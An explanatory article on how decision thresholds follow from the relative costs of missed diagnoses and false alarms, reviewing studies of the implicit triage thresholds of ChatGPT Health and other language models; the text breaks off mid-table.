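# How an AI advisor should pick a decision threshold when nobody states the costs

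## What is a decision threshold, and why does it depend on costs?

A decision threshold is the probability of disease above which someone acts on a risk estimate, for example by ordering a scan, taking a biopsy or going to the emergency department. An AI advisor is any system that gives a patient or clinician a recommendation, from a single-purpose diagnostic model to a general chatbot, and it needs a threshold as much as a doctor does. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and reasonable people disagree about that.

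A man's blood test shows a high level of prostate-specific antigen. A prediction model puts his risk of high-grade prostate cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, at 8%. If that estimate is right, 8 of every 100 men like him have the cancer. A biopsy would show whether he does, but it is invasive and painful and carries a risk of sepsis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes two patients who would see this choice differently. One has school-age children and badly wants any lethal cancer found while it is curable. The other dislikes the idea of invasive procedures.

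Suppose the father would accept up to 19 unnecessary biopsies to catch one cancer, and the other man would accept up to 4. If 100 men at 8% risk all have a biopsy, 8 turn out to have cancer and 92 don't, which is 11.5 unnecessary biopsies per cancer. That is below the father's limit and above the other man's, so the father should have the biopsy and the other man should wait, even though they agree on the risk and neither has misunderstood the medicine.

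### The two errors

A false negative is a failure to act on someone who has the condition, and a false positive is acting on someone who does not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition on whom the advisor acts, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the advisor leaves alone. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

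Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show the trade with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The model and the patients stay the same in every row here, and only the threshold moves:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged patients who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
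| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

So a risk model's sensitivity depends on the threshold, and a brochure that quotes a sensitivity without the threshold is incomplete. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Each point on the curve, called an operating point, shows the two rates at one threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a random person with the disease a higher risk than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

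AUC measures only ranking. Dividing every risk estimate by ten leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a patient whose risk is 40% is told 4% and goes home. The division breaks calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients who get an estimate of 10% have the disease.

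*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where this mattered on a national scale. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776) in data on two million patients, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select 206, including men whose real risk was well below 20%.

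### From costs to a threshold

If the probabilities are calibrated, a few lines of algebra give the best threshold. Let p be the probability that the person has the disease, M the cost of a miss (a false negative) and F the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

- Acting goes wrong only if the person is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
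- Not acting goes wrong only if the person is ill, so its expected cost is p × M.

At the threshold, t, the two are equal:

t × M = (1 − t) × F

t = F / (F + M) = 1 / (1 + M/F)

M/F is the cost ratio, the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. Acting has a lower average cost than holding off only when the probability is above t. Doubling both costs leaves t unchanged, because t depends only on their ratio. So nobody has to put a value on a missed cancer in money or years of life. They only have to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed cancer.

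| Cost ratio | Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies worth accepting per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 19 | 5% | 19 |

The father in the example has a ratio of 19 and a threshold of 5%, and the other man has a ratio of 4 and a threshold of 20%. A risk of 8% falls between the two thresholds. The ratio can also be below 1. Someone who thinks a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss should act only when the risk is above 10/11, or about 91%. That view would be strange for cancer, but perhaps less so for a drastic treatment of a mild condition.

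The 50% row matters because software often uses 0.5 as its default cut-off, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. For a prostate biopsy, a 50% threshold means that an unnecessary biopsy is just as bad as a missed cancer, which few men would accept.

Physicians know the formula as harm / (harm + benefit), the form Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines benefit as how much better off treatment leaves a person who has the disease, and harm as how much worse off it leaves a person who doesn't. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the approach to cases where the doctor can order another test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor leaves the patient alone below the lower threshold, tests between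 the two, and treats straight away above the higher one.

Strictly, the cost of a miss is the extra cost compared with having acted in time. "Benefit" is a more careful term, because treatment does not rescue everyone. Wynants and colleagues give an example for ovarian tumours, where the cost is the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for unneeded surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding the cancer therefore saves 95 − 15 = 80, so the cost ratio is 80/5 = 16 and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. Dividing 95 by 5 would give a ratio of 19 and a slightly lower threshold, because it counts deaths and illness that early detection would not have prevented.

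A better treatment lowers the threshold even if nobody's values change. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad side effect. Taking it makes sense once the risk of a heart attack reaches 10%, because the drug then lowers that risk by 1 percentage point, which matches the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, taking it would make sense from 5%.

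Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula assumes the probability of disease is independent of how bad the outcomes are. That works for a cancer that a pathologist confirms under a microscope, but it fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. The formula then counts the clot twice, as the probability and as the damage. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of the event with a threshold equal to the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents, as in the heart drug example. They then multiply this threshold by how much the patient minds the harm relative to the event. A patient who minds a major bleed twice as much as a clot has twice the threshold of one who minds them equally, so the threshold still depends on personal values.

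### Net benefit

Once a person has a threshold, it is possible to work out how much good a given rule does by that person's lights. The usual measure is net benefit, which Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, write as:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people assessed and t is the threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which is one divided by the cost ratio. It works as an exchange rate, in the phrase of *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), converting false positives into the currency of true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 cases per 100 people with no false alarms at all. Acting on nobody scores zero. (The idea is older than the name. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision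 curve analysis revisited*, trace it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called the same quantity, before rescaling, the "utility of the method".)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have the disease, and a rule acts on everyone whose estimated risk is 5% or more. The rule finds 90 of the 100 and raises 400 false alarms among the other 900.

For someone whose threshold is 5%, each false alarm has a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Net benefit is 0.090 − 0.400 × 0.053 = 0.069. This is higher than the net benefit of acting on nobody, which is 0, or of acting on all 1,000, which is 0.053.

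For someone whose threshold is 20%, each false alarm weighs 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the net benefit is 0.090 − 0.400 × 0.25 = −0.010. This person would be better off if nobody had a biopsy. The rule still finds the same 90 cancers, but at a cost ratio of 4 they are worth only 360 unnecessary biopsies, and the rule leads to 400.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quicker way to see this. A rule beats doing nothing exactly when the share of flagged people who have the disease is above the threshold. Here that share is 90 in 490, or 18.4%, so the rule beats doing nothing at the 5% threshold but not at the 20% threshold. A rule beats acting on everyone exactly when the share of unflagged people who have the disease is below the threshold. Here that share is 10 in 510, about 2%, so the rule passes this second test for both people.

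The problem for the second person is the cut-off, which somebody else picked, not the underlying model. With the same risk estimates and a cut-off of 20%, the rule would flag fewer people. If the estimates are well calibrated, it should on average do at least as well as either acting on nobody or acting on everybody. A single built-in threshold can make a useful model harmful for some of its users. No accuracy figure shows this, but a decision curve, which plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, does.

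### Why better prediction does not settle the threshold

The problem partly goes away as models improve. Suppose a new blood marker splits the 100 men at 8% into 80 whose risk is 1% and 20 whose risk is 36%. The father and the man who dislikes procedures now agree about all 100, because no one's risk falls between their thresholds of 5% and 20%. If the marker is weaker and splits the men into 50 at 2% and 50 at 14%, the two agree about the first group but still disagree about the second. More data on the second group's outcomes would only confirm the 14% figure.

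Better prediction raises the ROC curve, while costs determine which point on the curve to use. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best point is where the curve's slope equals the odds against disease in the population multiplied by the odds at the threshold. In the population of 1,000, the odds against disease are 9 to 1. A person with a 5% threshold should keep lowering the model's cutoff as long as each additional percentage point in the false positive rate adds at least 0.47 percentage points of sensitivity. With a 20% threshold, it must add at least 2.25. Only a perfect model, which gives everyone a risk of 0 or 1, has the same net benefit at every threshold, and no such model exists for prostate cancer.

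Experts also disagree about thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from several countries about using the ADNEX model for one decision, whether to perform advanced or conservative surgery, produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. These thresholds imply cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

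For language models too, estimating a risk is separate from deciding what to do about it. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that a low probability can still deserve the label "high risk" if a miss is bad enough, so even a model's one-word answer of "high" or "low" depends on an assumption about costs. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that no set of costs is correct everywhere in emergency triage. A crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may each reasonably want a different trade-off. Their paper was prompted by a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, missed about half of the emergencies.

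The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative costs that a threshold implies. An advisor that consistently acts at 10% behaves as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if its developers intended a different ratio or never discussed one.

An advisor that has the 8% estimate but doesn't know how the man feels about biopsies has four possible policies. It can apply the threshold in a clinical guideline, which means adopting the cost ratio of the people who wrote it. It can ask him how he weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, and work out his threshold from the answer. It can tell him that he should have the biopsy if his threshold is below 8% and wait if it is above. Or it can make no recommendation, whether it still reports the 8%, refers him to a clinician or says nothing.

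## What threshold do current advisors use when nobody gives them one?

An advisor may also follow none of these policies. If someone describes their symptoms to a chatbot and nobody mentions costs, the chatbot still either recommends the emergency department or doesn't. Its default threshold is the one implied by this behaviour. Much of the evidence on defaults comes from one test of ChatGPT Health and two research groups that reused the test's cases. One group looked for a hidden cost ratio, and the other checked how much the result depended on the format of the answers.

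### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York ran its main test from 9 to 11 January (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote each of 30 medical scenarios twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the resulting 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and whether there was a barrier to getting care, for a total of 960 responses.

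Every message ended with the same four options: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency room now (D). ChatGPT Health had to pick one, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians had independently used clinical guidelines to decide which options were right for each vignette. They accepted only one option for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring options for the other half.

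The product chose C instead of D in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Those responses come from just four vignettes, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes.

| Emergency vignette | Responses that advised waiting |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
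| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 |

Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 were asthma cases. The 16 variants of each vignette share nearly all their text, so the 64 emergency cases provide less evidence than 64 independent cases would. One peer reviewer objected that the product wasn't facing 960 separate tests if the variations hardly changed its output, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the emergency sample was small. In response to the reviews, they added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent all 128 variants to the emergency room. With those included, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. They ran the extra cases on 27 January, possibly on a different build of the product.

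In the asthma case, the patient has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The version with measurements also shows high carbon dioxide in the blood, which points to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It may have underestimated the probability of an emergency, or it may have made a reasonable estimate but required a higher probability before recommending emergency care. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considered the first explanation and asked whether the model had enough training on uncommon but dangerous conditions. If the second explanation is right, more medical training would not help much, because the problem is the threshold.

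The test also measured what happens when relatives play symptoms down. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the advice shifted from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the remark made no significant difference, and under-triage was slightly lower with it (13% against 18%). So the remark made borderline advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made the advice less urgent. A relative who has seen the patient might have useful information about the probability of an emergency, but the remark doesn't indicate how bad a miss would be. Because the test recorded only the final letter, its results can't show whether the remark affected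 the advisor's estimate of that probability or its view of how bad a miss would be.

### How to recover a threshold from behaviour

Yamin and colleagues asked other language models about the same cases to separate the probability from the threshold. Their method needs only text prompts.

1. Give the model a case and ask for the probability that this person needs emergency care now. The prompt doesn't mention costs or what anyone will do with the number.
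2. In a separate conversation, give it the same case and ask for a yes or no on going to the emergency department. This prompt doesn't mention costs either.
3. Repeat both queries for every case, which gives a list of probabilities paired with decisions.
4. Find the one threshold that best reproduces the decisions from the probabilities.
5. Convert the threshold t into a cost ratio, (1 − t)/t.

Suppose a model gives six patients probabilities of 2%, 5%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and outputs "no" for the first three and "yes" for the rest. Any threshold between 8% and 15% reproduces all six decisions, so the cost ratio is between 5.7 and 11.5. More patients with probabilities between 8% and 15% would narrow the range.

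Real answers are less tidy. A model might refer someone at 9% and not someone at 14%, so Yamin and colleagues fit a logistic curve, in which the chance of referral rises smoothly with the stated probability p:

chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp))

The fitted values of a and b are the ones that best match the decisions. The curve crosses 50% at p = −a/b, which is the recovered threshold. If a = −3 and b = 25, for example, the threshold is 12% and the cost ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7. The rule "refer above the recovered threshold" generally matched between 80% and 100% of each model's decisions, so a single threshold describes most of what the models did.

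The two queries have to be in separate conversations, because otherwise the model could adjust its probability to fit its decision or the reverse. Step 4 doesn't use the physicians' verdicts, so a dispute about whether a case was an emergency doesn't affect the recovered ratio. This means the procedure can also be part of an audit.

However, the recovered ratio is only relative to the model's own stated probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model assigns a 40% probability of needing emergency care to patients of whom only 10% turn out to need it, and refers patients at a stated 40% or above, the method recovers a cost ratio of 1.5. But the patients at that threshold have an actual risk of 10%, so the model is referring patients as if the cost ratio were 9. The second ratio matters to patients, and finding it requires outcome data or expert labels.

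### The defaults Yamin and colleagues found

The study tested six models (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash) at three reasoning levels each, for a total of 18 configurations. The reasoning level sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The study included GPT-5-mini because ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on it in January.

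For the main comparison they left out the 384 responses to vignettes where the physicians accepted either the emergency room or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That left 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. The AUC, calculated from the stated probabilities, was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the models in the main comparison, so all of them were very good at ranking emergencies above the other cases. Their decisions differed more:

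| Advisor, with no costs stated | Emergencies caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, from the original test | 48% | about 10% |
| The other model families | 94–100% | 12–28% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals rather than an inability to recognise emergencies. I would not extend that conclusion to all of the under-triage, because the AUC rests on the same four emergency vignettes as the 52%, two of asthma and two of DKA. A model gets a high AUC here by ranking those four above the 32 others, which is a narrow test of diagnostic skill.

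 The high AUC is therefore weaker support for the conclusion than it looks.

A second analysis used all 1,248 cases from the original study, including the textbook emergencies, and also counted as emergencies the cases where physicians would have accepted a wait of 24 to 48 hours. AUCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, and the detection rate was 42%, with 8% false alarms. The original physicians considered that wait acceptable in 448 of the 640 cases counted as emergencies, so they would have approved of the advice in many of the misses.

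The ratios recovered from all 1,248 cases reflected a moderate to strong priority on catching emergencies, so the default thresholds were below 50%. The ratios varied widely between models and shifted when the same model ran at a different reasoning level. A hospital that raises the reasoning level to get better answers, or lowers it to save money, may therefore unintentionally change how many people its advisor sends to the emergency department.

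The recovered defaults favour safety, yet the product reportedly built on one of these models missed half of the clear emergencies. Both can be true because the recovered ratio depends on the model's own probabilities, while the miss rate depends on the physicians' labels. A model that refers patients when the probability of an emergency is at least 15% has a cost ratio of almost 6, but it still doesn't send the asthma patient to the emergency department if it puts that patient's probability at 10%. The product also had its own system prompt and safeguards, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

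Yamin and colleagues caution that a threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. At the same false-alarm rate, applying a threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, so the product was below the model's ROC curve. They suggest that the product may not have acted on any single consistent cost ratio. They also couldn't rerun the product, because the January version is no longer publicly accessible. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable stand-in because its decisions matched the product's published ones more closely than any other model's did.

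Nobody has recovered a cost ratio for ChatGPT Health itself. In the original test, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked it for a confidence score, not the probability of an emergency, and found that within a given vignette the score didn't predict whether the answer was right.

The mistakes at the other end of the scale are also hard to explain with one cost ratio. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor to 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, which a general preference for saving resources would not produce. Four options need three thresholds, and a low one between A and B with a high one between C and D could fit the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that the answers drifted towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in training data. Reducing the scale to "emergency room or not", as the reanalysis did, hides this pattern.

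### What changed when the prompt stated a ratio

Yamin and colleagues then added a cost ratio to the prompt and repeated the yes-or-no question at seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. For 10:1, they set the cost of a missed emergency at 10 and the cost of an unnecessary visit at 1, and told the model to minimise the expected cost.

When given a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning correctly routed roughly 50% more of the emergencies in the main set, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the wider set, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Across all the models, the stated ratios moved decisions along most of the ROC curve, up to a sensitivity of about 100%.

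A lower threshold alone can't explain why the model caught more emergencies with no extra false alarms. Lowering the threshold moves an advisor along its ROC curve, and this gain means it started below the curve. Perhaps the explicit costs led the model to use its probability estimate more consistently. The prompt also mentioned training in decision analysis, which might have had a separate effect.

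Yamin and colleagues checked how closely the models followed the instruction by inferring a ratio from each new set of decisions and comparing it with the ratio in the prompt.

| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, reasoning on | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, reasoning off | Stayed within a narrow range that favoured safety |
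| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough |

The shortfall in the Claude models was largest at the extremes, when a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm or a tenth as bad. Stating the threshold directly in the prompt ("decide yes if the probability is at least 0.09") gave similar results to stating the costs.

Alternatively, a hospital can keep the threshold outside the model. It collects a modest number of cases reviewed by its clinicians, chooses a cost ratio, and finds the cut-off on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest total cost. Software then applies that cut-off to later cases. Even for the same cost ratio, the cut-off will differ between models because it corrects for each model's miscalibration. The method works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and real outcomes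 stays stable. If nobody has stated a ratio, Yamin and colleagues recommend that the system ask for one or apply an openly safety-first default.

### The answer format changes the miss rate

One peer reviewer had suggested that Ramaswamy and colleagues let the product answer in its own words. They kept the four letters because letters are easier to score reproducibly, and listed the choice as a limitation. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the comparison on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the 60 original vignettes without the variations in race, sex, relatives' remarks and barriers to care. They also rewrote each vignette in the style of a patient's message, keeping the facts the same, and a clinician checked the rewrites. On the four emergency vignettes, the share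 of answers below "emergency room now" was:

| Wording of the case | Original answer format | Free text | One letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% | not tested |
| Patient-style | not tested | 50% | 21% |

The miss rate in the highest cell is three times that in the lowest, even though the models, the facts and the four cases are the same throughout. Accuracy across all 60 vignettes varied much less, from 79% to 84%.

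All the free-text misses were scored as option C. For DKA without measurements, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two language models that scored the answers were told to ignore contingency advice, and they often recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the models being tested had to answer the same patient message with a single letter, they chose the emergency room every time.

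That answer fits Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold scheme better than a single threshold, with a home glucose reading as the test for cases between the two. About 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the model didn't know yet, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A model that must answer with a letter has to give a yes or a no in those middle cases, so the recovered threshold partly reflects the question format. Yamin and colleagues recovered their ratios only from yes-or-no answers, and the same models might show different defaults in conversation.

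The answer format doesn't always shift recommendations in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, generated by language models under a physician's direction, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in 25 of 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. So no simple correction would convert a miss rate measured with letter choices into one for conversational answers.

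They also question whether the asthma case is a clear emergency. The clinician who audited their results did not share the original physicians' view that the answer had to be D. If the asthma vignettes accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health's misses would fall from 33 of 64 to 5 of 32. The objection is more persuasive for the symptoms-only version, which most of their own models also rated below D in every format, than for the version with measurements. That version reports high carbon dioxide, and ChatGPT Health missed 13 of 16, while the six models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs with the original prompt.

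Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that each format produced a new response, so a difference between formats may come from a change in the advice, the scoring or both. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, or run the 16 variants. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four unvaried emergency vignettes, or 25%, which is the fair figure to compare with their 17%.

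### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

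The free-text results give some support to the point about follow-up questions. But only a test with a second turn could show that conversation fixes the misses, and a patient may not answer the question, own a glucose meter or come back to the chat. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy, complete vignettes were probably easier than real messages, though they accept that this also needs testing.

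Two later studies tested other chatbots. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found under-triage in 23 of 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). All 23 recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Much as with asthma, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified the less urgent advice by the absence of a standard emergency sign such as active suicidal intent. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage of high-risk respiratory questions in 4 of 50 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

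These rates are well below 52%, but they don't show that defaults have become safer, because the cases, models and scoring all differ. You also can't infer a threshold from a miss rate alone, since an advisor can miss few emergencies either by ranking patients well or by sending nearly everyone to hospital.

### Whom the default would suit

The evidence suggests that when the question is a plain yes or no and nobody states the costs, the threshold varies between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. It doesn't provide a cost ratio for ChatGPT Health or show that any model would keep its threshold in a real conversation.

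We can still work out from the error counts alone which patients ChatGPT Health's advice would have suited. In the 576 cases of the main comparison, the product caught 31 emergencies, missed 33 and raised about 50 false alarms. Of the 81 people it sent to the emergency room, 38% needed to be there. By the rule from the previous section, its advice beats sending nobody only for people whose threshold is below 38% (a cost ratio above 1.6). Of the 495 people it didn't send, 6.7% were emergencies, so its advice beats sending everybody only for people whose threshold is above 6.7% (a cost ratio below 14). Someone who thinks a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip would have done better, on these cases, to ignore the product and go to the emergency room every time.

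A model with the worst figures in the other models' range, 94% of emergencies caught and 28% false alarms, would catch about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and raise about 93 more false alarms. That is 3.2 extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught, so anyone with a cost ratio above 3.2 would be better off with any of those models' defaults. These cut-offs apply to a set of vignettes in which one case in nine is an emergency. If emergencies are rarer among the people who consult a chatbot, each extra one caught comes with more false alarms, and only a higher cost ratio justifies the more cautious default.

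## Is there a neutral threshold that needs no costs?

Every rule for choosing a threshold implies a cost ratio, including the several that seem to rely on statistics alone. A developer might look for such a rule to avoid deciding how bad a missed cancer is. But any rule sets the threshold at some probability, and solving the formula from the first section for the cost ratio shows what that probability implies.

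### The 50% cutoff

Acting whenever illness is more likely than not implies a cost ratio of 1, even though it sounds even-handed. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) call the 50% cutoff a convention and find it well motivated only if the two errors cause equal losses and the prediction model is correct.

A developer can arrive at a 50% threshold without choosing it, by maximising accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so with calibrated probabilities a 50% threshold maximises it. For the 100 men with an 8% risk of high-grade prostate cancer, that threshold means no biopsies, 8 missed cancers and an accuracy of 92%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024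 conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure, reported in more than half of the papers on binary classifiers.

### Youden's index

Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In his original paper, Youden described the index as treating false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only if half the population has the disease.

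To see why, take n people, of whom a share P have the disease, and consider flagging one more person whose probability of disease is p. On average this raises sensitivity by p/(nP) and lowers specificity by (1 − p)/(n(1 − P)). The index goes up if

p/P > (1 − p)/(1 − P)

which simplifies to p > P. With calibrated probabilities, then, the best threshold on Youden's index is the prevalence, and the implied cost ratio is (1 − P)/P.

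| Prevalence | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 1/3 |

The ratio changes with the population. Lung cancer, for example, is more common in men than in women, but Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who would consider a missed cancer less serious in a man for that reason.

Youden's index can give a threshold far from a sensible one. Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, predicted which patients due for a CT scan of the heart's arteries would go on to have invasive angiography, in which a doctor threads a catheter into those arteries. In Calgary 13.2% did, and Youden's index gave a threshold of 13.4%, which treats a false negative as about 6.5 times as bad as a false positive. The decision was whether to skip the scan and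 go straight to angiography. A false positive means an unneeded invasive procedure, while a false negative means only one extra scan, so Chunta and colleagues put the relevant thresholds above about 50%. The Youden threshold flags 39% of the Calgary patients, but only 8 of the 8,823 had a predicted probability above 50%.

In Ottawa, where 3.0% of patients had the procedure, the same index would imply a ratio of about 32, and nothing about the catheter explains the difference.

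Smits objects to using the index by default but defends it for some screening programmes. If a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a high cost ratio may be reasonable, and the index happens to imply one.

Rebalancing the training data has the same effect. Developers often add or reweight cases until the healthy and the ill count equally, then apply a 50% cutoff. This multiplies everyone's estimated odds of disease by (1 − P)/P, so a stated 50% corresponds to a real probability of P, which is Youden's threshold. Dominitz and Manski write that they are perplexed that those who recommend rebalancing offer no analysis of why imbalance is a problem.

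### Minimax regret

A more careful developer might put bounds on the unknown costs. Suppose the advisor knows only that the man with the 8% risk has a threshold between 5% and 20%. Regret is the extra expected cost of a decision compared with the best decision for his actual threshold. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds. We scale the two costs to sum to 1, so a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t.

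- The expected costs of acting and waiting, (1 − p) × t and p × (1 − t), differ by p − t.
- If the advisor says "act", the worst case is a man whose threshold is U, and the regret is U − p.
- If the advisor says "wait", the worst case is a man whose threshold is L, and the regret is p − L.
- Acting has the smaller worst case when U − p < p − L, which means p > (L + U)/2.

So the threshold is the midpoint, 12.5%. At a risk of 8%, the man could have up to 12 points of regret from acting and up to 3 from waiting, so the advice is to wait. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a matching rule for the reverse case, in which a clinician knows the threshold but has only a range for the probability. The clinician should treat if the midpoint of that range is above the threshold.

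The weak step is the scaling of the costs. One person's threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but minimax regret compares regret between possible people, so it needs a common unit of cost. Net benefit uses a different unit: it counts every true positive as 1 and weights a false alarm by the odds at the threshold. With that unit, the same steps lead to acting when the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), exceed the average of the odds at L and U. The odds at 5% and 20% are 0.053 and 0.25, and their mean, 0.151, corresponds to a threshold of 13.1%. One could equally well fix the cost of a false alarm at 1, and the rule would then average the ratios of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm.

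| Held equal for everyone | Range 5% to 20% | Range 5% to 50% | No bounds (0% to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
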